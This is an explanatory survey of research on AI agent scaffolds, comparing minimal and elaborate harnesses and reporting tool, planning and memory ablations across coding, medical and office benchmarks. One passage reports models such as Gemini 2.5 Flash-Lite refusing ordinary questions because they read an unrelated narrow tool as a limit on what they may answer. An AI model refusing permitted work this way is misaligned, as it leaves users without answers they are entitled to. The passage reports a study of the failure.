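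ZeroClaw's advantage disappeared on medical tasks. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 tasks, three times each. Averaged over the models, ZeroClaw ranked last, behind OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code. One group of 23 questions requires finding a fact in a patient history too long for the context window. With Gemma4-26B-A4B, Codex answered 77 percent of these correctly and ZeroClaw 49 percent. The histories are ordinary files, so Codex may have benefited from the good file-search tools it has as a coding product.

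The medical tasks also include 24 browser workflows, such as resolving an insurance denial across several hospital and insurer websites. ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Hermes each completed between 1 and 4 percent of them when running Gemma, too few to rank the scaffolds. OpenClaw used nearly 12 million tokens per attempt and Hermes about 4 million.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covered more scaffolds and stronger models. It tested seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or filing application documents. Each configuration had one run, and a program checked the finished files and gave partial credit. No scaffold was best for all ten models.

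The lightest scaffold, Nanobot, which its developers call "ultra-lightweight", did worst. It averaged 59.7 points over all the tasks, including a further 26 that involve images, while the five best scaffolds averaged 65.3 to 66.3. Nanobot was also the most expensive, at 44 cents per task, compared with 15 cents for OpenClaw. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot sent the model an average of 38 requests per task, and no other scaffold sent more than about 15.

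Nanobot is light but less minimal than mini-SWE-agent, because it shortens the history automatically. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 of its runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 38 of them, Nanobot replaced a tool's output with a notice before the model saw the output. This can't happen in a bare loop, which never removes anything. In one run, the model kept rereading small pieces of the source files and didn't start writing its solution until the 46th request.

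Goose's performance depended heavily on the model. Its only tools for reading files are a shell and an image reader, and most models used the shell without trouble. Goose was the best of the seven scaffolds for both GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash. Qwen3.8-27B, however, kept calling tools named `read` and `read_file`, which Goose doesn't have. It scored 25.9 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode, which has such a tool. The bad calls occurred on 33 tasks, so the missing tool explains only part of this gap. On other tasks, the model reached the right decisions but then kept reconsidering the details without writing anything down.

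### Terminal work

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 difficult command-line tasks. The hundred-line mini-SWE-agent scored 33.9 percent with GPT-5, while OpenAI's own Codex scored 49.6 percent, even though command-line work should suit mini-SWE-agent. Guo and colleagues took these figures from the public leaderboard, where settings and budgets can differ between entries, but the gap of about 14 tasks is the clearest loss for an agent of that size outside SWE-bench.

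Developers have also raised scores on this benchmark by adding to a scaffold without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues cite one case in which changes to the prompts, the surrounding software and the checking of results raised a score from 52.8 to 66.5 percent. In another, an automated search for a better scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. The teams reported these gains themselves, and picking the best of many scaffolds can exaggerate the gain.

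Small scaffolds can be far cheaper on a short, well-defined job. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave seven scaffolds the same job in a private code repository. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. They tested five models, though not every model in every scaffold, and ran each configuration once. They checked the repository afterwards instead of trusting the agent's report.

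When all seven scaffolds used only ordinary command-line programs, two deliberately minimal ones, pi and Tau, typically needed about 15,000 and 16,000 input tokens. The other five needed 5 to 28 times as many. Claude Code needed the most, although its figure is based on only two completed runs. The amount of text the models wrote hardly varied, so most of the difference came from what each scaffold sent to the model.

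The saving is larger here than on long bug fixes because short runs build up little history, so the standing text accounts for most of the cost. Claude Code's runs had around 22,000 tokens of context before the model did anything.

There is only weak evidence that the small scaffolds are also more reliable. pi and Tau completed all eight of their runs, and the other five scaffolds completed 32 of 38. If the six failures had been spread at random over the 46 runs, there would have been about a 29 percent chance that pi and Tau had none. When Alier Forment and colleagues repeated the runs that used locally hosted models, Tau failed one of its twelve runs.

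### Scaffold or model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often affects the score at least as much as the choice among models of similar strength. In one example, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro when run in the same scaffold, but switching Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

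A single large gap is easy to find if one looks through enough leaderboards, so a grid of every model in every scaffold is better evidence. Wang and colleagues built one and wrote each average score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The interaction is how much better or worse a model does in a particular scaffold than the separate effects of the model and the scaffold would predict. Squaring each term and adding it up over all the runs shows how much of the total variation it accounts for. The scaffold and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter. *Agents' Last Exam* also suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold, because scores varied far more between models than between scaffolds.

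The answer depends heavily on which models are compared. In the *Harness-Bench* results, average scores range from 52.8 to 70.7 across the ten models and from 60.2 to 67.4 across the seven scaffolds. Without the two weakest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the range is 4.9 points for models and 4.3 for scaffolds. These similar ranges seem to support Zhang and colleagues, although Nanobot causes most of the scaffold spread. The other six scaffolds are within 1.5 points of each other, so for a strong model on these tasks, avoiding Nanobot mattered more than finding the best scaffold.

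### Where the simple scaffold won, tied or lost

| Type of task | Simpler scaffold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easier research questions (GAIA Level 1) | ReAct | About level for the three strongest models |
| Harder research questions (GAIA Level 2) | ReAct | Lost with four of the five models, but had different tools |
| Everyday jobs with custom tools (ClawEval) | ReAct, ZeroClaw | Won, with more direct access to the tools |
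| Medical tasks | ZeroClaw | Ranked last of five |
| Office workflows (*Harness-Bench*) | Nanobot | Lowest average score and highest cost |
| Hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | mini-SWE-agent | Lost with GPT-5 |
| A short repository job | pi, Tau | About level on completion, much cheaper |

Nanobot and ZeroClaw are small products with features of their own, so their losses are weak evidence about a bare agent loop. The bare loop lost twice, on GAIA Level 2, where it had different tools, and on Terminal-Bench, where the evidence is two leaderboard entries. None of these studies compares minimal and elaborate scaffolds closely enough to show which is better at navigating live websites.

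## Which added components help, and which lower the score?

Codex beat mini-SWE-agent on hard command-line tasks, Nanobot came last on office work, and mini-SWE-agent tied with Claude Code, but none of these results shows which components affected the scores. To isolate a component's effect, a researcher has to add it to a scaffold and change nothing else.

### Why comparing two products isn't enough

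Testing for monotonic returns requires two scaffolds, and the larger must contain everything in the smaller. Pairs of products almost never meet that condition. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven coding agents and found that each part was built very differently from one agent to another. mini-SWE-agent has one tool and keeps its whole history, while Claude Code has 43 tools and Codex maintains a memory across sessions. Many such differences are replacements rather than additions. Claude Code's prompt isn't mini-SWE-agent's prompt with extra text, and a summarised history doesn't contain the full one.

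A product can therefore score lower than a simpler one even if every component in it helps. Suppose two products share a core that solves 60 percent of tasks by itself. One adds a single well-designed editing tool and reaches 70 percent. The other adds five features that each add one percentage point, and reaches only 65 percent.

An ablation avoids this problem because it adds or removes one component and keeps the other components, the model, the tasks and the budget the same.

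The free-disposal argument applies only to components the model can ignore, such as tools and subagents. The model can't avoid having its history summarised, because the scaffold removes the original text before the next call. If summarising lowers the score, it shows that adding a component can hurt performance, but it isn't evidence against the free-disposal argument.

### Six additions to mini-SWE-agent

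The most direct test comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*. They built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with extra components that a researcher can switch on separately. They ran it on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent gets a working program without its source code and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. These were the additions:

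- File tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files.
- Planning, in the form of a to-do list of up to ten items that the model updates and sees again in its prompt.
- Skills, which are written guides to jobs such as diagnosing a failed build. The prompt has only a short catalogue, and the model loads a guide when it wants one.
- Context compression, which saves large outputs to a file, leaves a short preview in the conversation, and trims or summarises the history once it gets too long.
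- General subagents for five stages of software development, from analysing requirements to repairing defects.
- Task-specific subagents, which study how the original program behaves, compare the new program's output with it, and review the result before submission.

The table shows how each addition changed the ProgramBench score, in percentage points, and how much it changed the number of input tokens.

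| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Score, Qwen3.7-Max | Score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Input tokens, Qwen | Input tokens, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Planning | small gain | small gain | +21% | +4% |
| Skills | small gain | larger gain | +13% | +3% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% | +52% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
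| All six | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

Without any additions, mini-SWE-agent scored 42.88 with Qwen and 45.14 with DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues don't define the score, but their examples suggest it is the average share of tests the new program passes.

They also report no reruns, so the small effects are uncertain. If the tasks were pass or fail, and 13 percent of outcomes changed on a rerun as they did on the hard SWE-bench tasks, the difference between two runs on 200 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Partial credit probably makes that figure smaller. The loss from context compression is therefore unlikely to be chance, particularly as it occurred with both models, and it is enough to show that adding a component can lower the score.

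Compression also shortened the average run, from 104 steps to 62 with Qwen and from 142 to 54 with DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues think that compression removed requirements and other details the agent needed later. If so, replacing large outputs with short previews could have caused most of the harm. The summaries probably weren't the main cause, because NanoHarness starts to compress the history at 350,000 tokens, and the average call in the uncompressed runs contained only about 38,000 tokens with Qwen and 71,000 with DeepSeek.

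Both kinds of subagent hand part of the work to a separate run of the model, but they had opposite effects on the score. General subagents made DeepSeek read 50% more tokens and lowered its score. Some of the gain from task-specific subagents may come from the advice they contain. They are told to compare the new program's output with the original's, which is close to what the benchmark checks. The same advice in mini-SWE-agent's prompt might have raised its score too, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that.

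### The full set still scored highest

Surprisingly, the agent with all six additions (last row) outscored every agent with only one, even though two of the six lowered the score when added alone.

The full set beat the best single addition, the task-specific subagents, by only 1.5 points with Qwen and 1.8 with DeepSeek. The tests weren't rerun, so gaps this small could be chance. The full set beat plain mini-SWE-agent by much more, with modest extra input. It also came close to two much bigger products. With Qwen it scored 50.25, compared with 51.68 for OpenCode and 52.33 for Claude Code, and with DeepSeek it was within 1.5 points of both.

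The gains weren't additive, either. With Qwen, file tools and task-specific subagents would together add 10.5 points if their effects were independent, but the full set of components added only 7.4. With DeepSeek, the figures are 8.0 and 6.2. The tools and subagents may fix some of the same failures, or the harmful components may still have lowered the score within the full set.

Hu and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they never tested the full set with just one component removed. Suppose, to simplify, that the bare agent scores 43, adding only compression lowers that to 38, and adding all six components raises it to 50. Without compression, the other five might score 53, in which case compression still lowers the score by three points and the best scaffold is one that wasn't tested. Or the other five might score 48, in which case adding compression to them raises the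 score by two points. The results are compatible with both. Six components that can each be on or off make 64 possible scaffolds, and Hu and colleagues tested eight.

Compression may have had a different effect when combined with the other additions. Alone, it cut the number of steps by 41 percent with Qwen and 62 percent with DeepSeek. With all six additions, the number of steps rose by 28 percent and 43 percent, respectively. Whatever made agents finish early with compression alone had disappeared or mattered much less. The file tools might explain this, since they let the model read a file in limited portions, which leaves fewer large outputs to compress.

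Hu and colleagues also counted how often the agents ran the original program they were rebuilding. For jq, a tool for processing data files, mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times without covering its main functions, and its new version passed 25 percent of the tests. NanoHarness ran it 43 times and passed 68 percent. For the calendar program calcurse, mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times before it began writing and passed 62 percent of the tests, while NanoHarness ran it 45 times and passed 75 percent. These are two selected examples, but they show that NanoHarness's additions can make an agent explore less on one task and more on another.

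A scaffold can be the best one available even if some of its components lower the score when added alone. Because adding components can raise or lower the score, a larger scaffold may or may not beat a smaller one.

### The gain depends on the model and the task

Hu and colleagues also compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode as whole products, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models with reasoning turned off. Neither scaffold includes all of the other's components, so the results can't test whether adding components always improves performance, but they show where a more elaborate product is likely to help.

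On a random sample of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank as the Qwen models got stronger, from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. The pattern was less regular with DeepSeek. OpenCode hardly helped the old DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle generations more, and made almost no difference to the newest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model scored 34.3 percent in OpenCode and 33.7 percent in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks. Even the 2.7-point lead with Qwen3.7-Max could be chance, because two runs on 300 tasks would typically differ by about two points by chance alone.

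On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the leads of three scaffolds over mini-SWE-agent also shrank from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the Claude 4 models. Hu and colleagues collected the scores of older Claude models that had entries in several scaffolds. SWE-agent's lead fell from 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenHands's fell from 13.6 to 5.5. The third scaffold, listed as Tools, led by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.

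Some of this shrinkage is automatic, because a stronger model leaves fewer failures for a better scaffold to fix. mini-SWE-agent failed 47 percent of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. As a share of those failures, SWE-agent's lead fell from 20 to 12 percent and OpenHands's from 29 to 16 percent, so their advantage did decline. The Tools scaffold's lead stayed at about a fifth of the failures with both models, so nearly all of its apparent decline came from there being fewer failures to fix.

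On more open-ended work, the trend reversed. On a sample of 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest model in each family consistently did better in OpenCode. Results were similar on the 54 tasks in GitTaskBench, where the agent must use an existing code repository for a practical job, except that the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. Weaker models seemed unable to make use of the more complex product. Both samples are small, but the results resemble those of the GAIA experiment, in which the strongest Claude model gained the most from a multi-agent scaffold on the harder questions.

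DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows most clearly how much the task matters. Moving it from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode added 0.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and 7.3 points on the full ProgramBench. The model failed two thirds of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the small gain there. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes only a few functions, while rebuilding a program can require tens of thousands of lines. Developers may also have trained their models more heavily on bug fixing.

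### Planning and extra tools, on and off

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of ablations in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They wrote their own scaffold around a plain agent loop and varied its planning, tools and memory handling. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and one Mistral model on all 500 tasks in Verified and the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model was run with 22 settings on each benchmark, for 176 in total.

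The experiments on planning and tools started from a scaffold with everything switched on and a context window of 128,000 tokens. Some runs removed the planning component, and others removed the special tools for files, searching and fetching web pages, leaving the model with a shell. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the full scaffold.

| Benchmark and model | Full scaffold | Without planning | Shell only |
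|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6%* | 10.2%* |
| Verified, Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Verified, Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4%* |
| Verified, Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4%* |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5% | 9.0% | 3.4%* |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Terminal-Bench, Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9% | 46.1% | 50.6% |
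| Terminal-Bench, Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 37.1% | 39.3% | 43.8% |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's pass rate on Verified. Without a plan, that model ended 69 percent of its runs before editing anything, compared with 28 percent with one. The three larger models did slightly better without planning in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. None of these five differences is significant alone, and if planning made no difference, all five would still be in the same direction about 6 percent of the time.

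Planning cut the cost of a Verified task for the two strongest models, by 30 percent with the largest Nemotron model and 32 percent with Mistral, mostly because the agent did less checking after making its fix. A company might accept a score drop of half a point or two points for that saving, but someone who wants the model's highest score would probably leave planning off.

The largest Nemotron model solved 18 fewer Verified tasks with the full scaffold than with only a shell, at more than twice the cost. On Terminal-Bench it solved five fewer, which isn't a significant difference. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of free disposal, because the full scaffold included the shell and the model could have used only that.

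Fan and colleagues point out that the special tools came with their own instructions, safety checks and automatic error reports, so the experiment tested them all together. Each setting also had only one run, and a significant effect from a single run often shrinks when someone repeats the experiment. Still, the researchers corrected their significance threshold for the number of comparisons, and this is the best evidence so far that tools a model doesn't have to use can lower its score.

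A shell alone isn't enough for every model. Nemotron-3 30B lost 15 points on Verified without the special tools. It often tried to call tools it no longer had, and 66 percent of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such a call. Mistral lost 23 points on Verified but gained nearly 7 on Terminal-Bench, although the gain isn't significant. With all the tools available, Mistral used the shell for 72 percent of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40 percent on Verified, so removing the other tools took away far fewer of its usual actions on Terminal-Bench.

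### Memory handling pays when the window is small

The same study has some of the strongest evidence for a richer scaffold. Fan and colleagues tested four ways of keeping the agent's history short against a baseline that left the history uncut and ended the run when it outgrew the context window. The scaffold could replace old tool outputs with brief placeholders, do the same but let the model retrieve the originals, summarise older messages, or combine all of these.

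With a window of 32,000 tokens, memory handling raised the pass rate on Verified by an average of 35.7 points. At that window size, the largest Nemotron model solved 6.4 percent of the tasks with a bare history and 58.4 percent with summaries. The average gain on Verified fell to 15.9 points at 64,000 tokens, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, it fell from 9.5 points to 2.8 over the same range.

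Nearly all of this gain came from runs that would otherwise have stopped when they outgrew the context window. With a 32,000-token window, 79 percent of the Verified runs with a bare history outgrew it, compared with 9 percent at 128,000 tokens. No runs with memory handling did so. No method scored significantly below the bare history at any window size.

This result is consistent with the losses from context compression on ProgramBench because the two experiments tested different situations. Compression saves a run that would have failed because its history didn't fit in the context window. When the history already fits, compression removes information and helps only if the model works better with less to read. The average call on ProgramBench was far below the length at which NanoHarness starts to compress the history, so the agents had little to gain from compression.

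In more than half of the settings that included a retrieval tool, no model in Fan and colleagues' experiment ever called it. Adding the tool to the placeholders raised the score in 15 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in three, with an average change of −0.4 points. An added component can therefore go unused with little effect on the score, at least when it is one small tool that takes up little room in the prompt.

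The combined method, which was the most elaborate version, did about as well as the others and had the lowest average cost for seven of the eight pairs of model and benchmark. It clears old tool outputs early, which costs nothing, so it needs fewer summaries, each of which requires another call to the model.

### When one search tool did worse than none

The idea that a tool's design matters more than its presence goes back to the first *SWE-agent* paper, in which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that models need an interface built for them, much as programmers benefit from a code editor. They gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for searching, viewing and editing files, on top of an ordinary shell, and tested it on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite.

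SWE-agent solved 18.0 percent of the tasks, while the same model with only a shell solved 11.0 percent, a difference of 21 tasks. Both agents had seen a worked example. Yang and colleagues also report a gain of 10.7 points, but that is over a shell agent that hadn't seen one. The cost per solved task rose only from $1.46 to $1.67. Since SWE-agent includes the shell, the 7.0-point gain measures the effect of the components added to it, and it is some of the best early evidence for adding to a scaffold.

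They then changed one part at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Editing command without a syntax check | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history instead of shortened old outputs | 15.0% |
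| No worked example | 16.3% |

The standard search command lists up to 50 matches at once and displays a prompt to narrow the search if there are more. The alternative worked like the search in a typical code editor, where the user steps through the matches. GPT-4 Turbo stepped through every match, which used up its budget or its context window. It solved 54 tasks with the standard command, 47 with no special search, and 36 with the alternative.

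The agent solved 11 fewer tasks with the bad search tool than with none, and seven more with the good one. Either difference could be partly chance, but the 18-task gap between the two tools is more secure. There is therefore no general answer to whether search tools help. The same is true of subagents, which helped or hurt on ProgramBench depending on what they were used for.

The editing command also shows that components can depend on each other. Removing it lowered the score by 7.7 points, slightly more than the whole interface had gained over a plain shell, so the search commands, file viewer and shortened history gave no benefit until the agent could also edit files easily. A researcher who had added those three first, one at a time, might have discarded them all.

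These experiments used a model from 2023. mini-SWE-agent's later scores show that newer models can edit files well with only a shell, so the commands that led to 21 more solved tasks in 2024 would probably lead to far fewer now.

Developers can also be wrong about which of their own components matters. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested Mingbird, a scaffold they had built for very small models. Its central idea is that the program checks the finished files before accepting the model's claim to be done. They ran four models with between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters on 18 tasks, scored from 0 to 1. Switching off all six checks had no clear effect on the average score at any model size. But removing a seemingly minor rule that stops the agent from repeating an action lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41 and left eight of the 18 tasks without any output.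 Wang and Huang attribute Mingbird's lead over other scaffolds to its runs producing output more often.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

A scaffold should get better with each release if its developers keep the additions that help and drop the rest. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent. They ran 35 successive releases with the same model on the same 50 tasks from Verified, twice each.

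The pass rate averaged 30.5 percent across releases and showed no significant trend. One of the earliest releases, v0.0.14, had the highest score, at 39.0 percent, and the lowest score was 23.0 percent. Token use increased, with the first nine releases using about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000. The instructions and tool descriptions had grown by about 8 percent, and the agent took 18 percent more turns, each of which resends the whole conversation.

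A large part of the variation in score between the releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested is noise, though some releases probably were better than others. The researchers treat the variation as a real effect of the code changes because their two rounds of runs gave similar results overall, but that conclusion is too strong. The two runs of a release disagreed on 12.3 percent of the tasks, close to the 13 percent that changed on a rerun in the study of seven models and three scaffolds. With two runs on 50 tasks, a release's score then has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the scores of 35 equally good releases would be expected to span about ten points. The actual scores spanned 16 points.

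The pass rate rose from 27 to 34 percent between v0.5.0 and v0.5.1, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues point to a five-line change in the model's default sampling settings as a possible cause. They may be right, but over 34 release-to-release steps, a seven-point rise would happen about once by chance.

The changes in token use are easier to trace. Between v0.1.4 and v0.1.5, released a day apart, token use rose by 52 percent while the pass rate stayed at 26.0 percent. Version 0.1.5 had rewritten search tools and changed how tool outputs were presented to the model. The project's automatic tests all passed because they check whether the software runs, not how well the agent performs or how many tokens it uses.

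The study can't show that Qwen Code's additions were useless. A release can fix faults, remove old features and replace one tool with another, so later versions don't contain everything in the earlier ones. Releases with a larger share of new features tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.44), but that link mostly disappeared when the researchers looked at changes from one release to the next. Useful and harmful additions may have cancelled each other out. The model, which has only about three billion parameters active at a time, could also have limited the scores. Every task had a ten-minute cutoff, which may have penalised releases that took more turns.

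## Why can an agent do worse when it is given more?

The largest Nemotron model solved 18 more bugs with only a shell than with the same shell plus several special tools. This shouldn't happen according to the free-disposal argument, because the model could have used the shell and ignored the other tools. The argument is valid, so one of its premises must be false for real agents.

### The premise that fails

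The argument compares the best policy available with each toolset. An agent benefits from the larger set only if it finds the best policy that set allows, and does so without extra effort. A language model doesn't search for the best policy. Its training has fixed how it responds to any input, and the scaffold supplies the input.

When the model has the tools in A, it reads a text c(A) that includes their descriptions. M(c) is the policy it follows after reading a text c. The expected pass rate is V(M(c(A))) with the tools in A alone, and V(M(c(A ∪ B))) when the tools in B are added. Both policies belong to Π(A ∪ B), but neither has to be the best one there, so either can have the higher pass rate. The extra descriptions change what the model reads from the first step, even if it never calls a new tool.

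The best policy for fixing the Django username bug would not use the browser, because the task doesn't need it. But a real model may read ten web pages about Python patterns and run out of budget before it edits a file.

The inequality doesn't apply to components the model can't skip, such as automatic summaries or a compulsory review step, because adding them rules out some policies that were possible in the smaller scaffold.

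### Choosing after the runs are complete

Free disposal does hold when a reliable selector outside the model chooses which result to submit. Suppose an evaluator runs each task once in a small scaffold and once in a large one, and a perfect selector submits a correct result whenever either run produces one. The combined system solves every task that either scaffold solved, so it can't score below either of them, though it costs as much as running both.

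An imperfect selector may still be good enough. Let a be the share of tasks that only the small scaffold solved, b the share that only the large one solved, and q the chance that the selector picks the correct result on such a task. The combined system beats both scaffolds if:

q > max(a, b) / (a + b)

If the two scaffolds are equally good, any selector that beats a coin toss helps. If only the small scaffold can solve 4 percent of the tasks and only the large one can solve another 9 percent, the selector has to choose correctly on more than 69 percent of those tasks, or it will do no better than the large scaffold alone and may do worse.

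*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) cites mathematical proof checkers as selectors that never accept a wrong answer, but most tasks have nothing comparable. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) sampled several attempts at tasks in coding, search, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one success by roughly half. But the models often failed to identify the successful attempt, and sometimes chose worse as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5 generally judged the attempts less accurately than the models that had produced them did.

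### Harm from tools the model never calls

The clearest evidence that an unused tool can lower a score comes from *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 500 simple questions, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Each model answered every question once with no tool and once with a tool from the same field that couldn't answer it, such as a current-weather lookup. Accuracy averaged 98.2 percent without the tool and 63.5 percent with it.

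| Model | No tool | Unneeded tool | Called the tool | Unneeded tool plus instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

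Flash-Lite lost 76 points, and its tool calls account for at most 7.8 of them. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but with the weather lookup available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The model seems to have treated the narrow tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer.

The last column supports that reading. Paturi and colleagues added a short instruction explaining that tools are optional and don't restrict the questions a model may answer. Average accuracy rose to 88.0 percent. With the instruction, however, GPT-OSS 20B called the tool for only 72.4 percent of the questions that needed it, down from 94.4 percent.

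This experiment directly refutes free disposal for these models, but its results are weak evidence about coding agents. The questions were one-line trivia, and each model saw each question only once per condition. Having a browser is also unlikely to make a model refuse to fix a bug.

A tool can also replace a method that worked better. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models a calculator for school mathematics problems, most of which contained distracting text. They added the parts of the tool system one at a time. GPT-4.1-mini scored as follows:

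- 90.7 percent when it reasoned step by step without tools.
- 86.8 percent with a prompt in the format for tool calls, but no tool.
- 48.8 percent with a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful.
- 76.6 percent with a working calculator.

They attribute the 38-point drop at the third step to the procedure for calling tools, and the 28-point recovery at the fourth to the calculator itself. Both figures are probably too large, since a model that relies on a broken calculator will make mistakes just because it is broken. The net loss of 14 points is easier to interpret. The distracting text doesn't explain this loss, because the gap was slightly wider on problems without distractions (93.2 against 75.4 percent). On HotPotQA, where the tools searched and read text, the three models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

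Li and colleagues tested how surplus tools affect agents on real tasks. They ran ten models on seven benchmarks, first with the tools meant for each benchmark and then with the tools of all seven pooled. Every model's average score fell. GPT-5's average dropped from 60.9 to 47.1, and its score on a customer-service benchmark dropped from 60 to 32. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost much less. Its seven scores average 48.4 with the matching tools and 48.0 with the pooled ones, although Li and colleagues report the pooled average as 45.0.

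Sonnet even improved on one set of web research questions, from 16.2 to 23.1 percent. Models that gained on search tasks had found useful tools from other benchmarks, such as one that searches a model library directly. The pooled condition also used a single set of instructions for every kind of task, so the extra tools may not explain the whole drop elsewhere.

The number of surplus tools may matter less than what they are. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that success rates decline for several models as the number of irrelevant tools grows. But in *ToolMATH* (2026), GPT-4o-mini did about equally well with the distractor setting at 10 and at 50, as long as it had the tools it needed. In Paturi and colleagues' experiment, a single tool was enough to lower performance, and the models did worst when its function was closely related to the question. When given a tool for definite integrals, the median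 model answered just 37 percent of questions about indefinite integrals.

### Longer input

Every tool description, instruction and old output also makes the input longer, and length alone can hurt performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), researchers padded exam questions to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat the relevant passage word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 percent. Padding with blank space caused the same kind of failure. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and newer models may lose much less accuracy.

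Coding agents seem to tolerate a moderate amount of extra text. Many projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that gives agents style rules and a description of the code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with such files. Files written by a model slightly lowered the success rate and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither effect was statistically significant. All the files increased the cost and the number of steps. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no effect on correctness in three Python projects, though it could rule out only benefits larger than about 10 to 15 points.

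Claude Code's tie with mini-SWE-agent is consistent with this, since Claude Code starts every task with about 16,000 more tokens of fixed text. For a strong model on a short bug fix, the extra text either does little harm or contains something useful that offsets the harm.

### Small errors over many steps

Components such as planners and reviewers usually add steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. At 0.98 per step, this gives 82 percent over 10 steps and 45 percent over 40. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which success falls to a given level s:

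H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 98% reliable at each step can take about 34 steps before its chance of finishing without an error falls to 50%. At 99% reliability, it can take about 69. A component that doubles the number of steps therefore has to halve the error rate at each step to keep the same overall chance of success.

Neither assumption holds exactly. Sinha and colleagues tested the first with a task that needs no planning. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number in a list, and added it to a running total. Most models almost never failed on the first turn, but even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. The error rate rose during the run.

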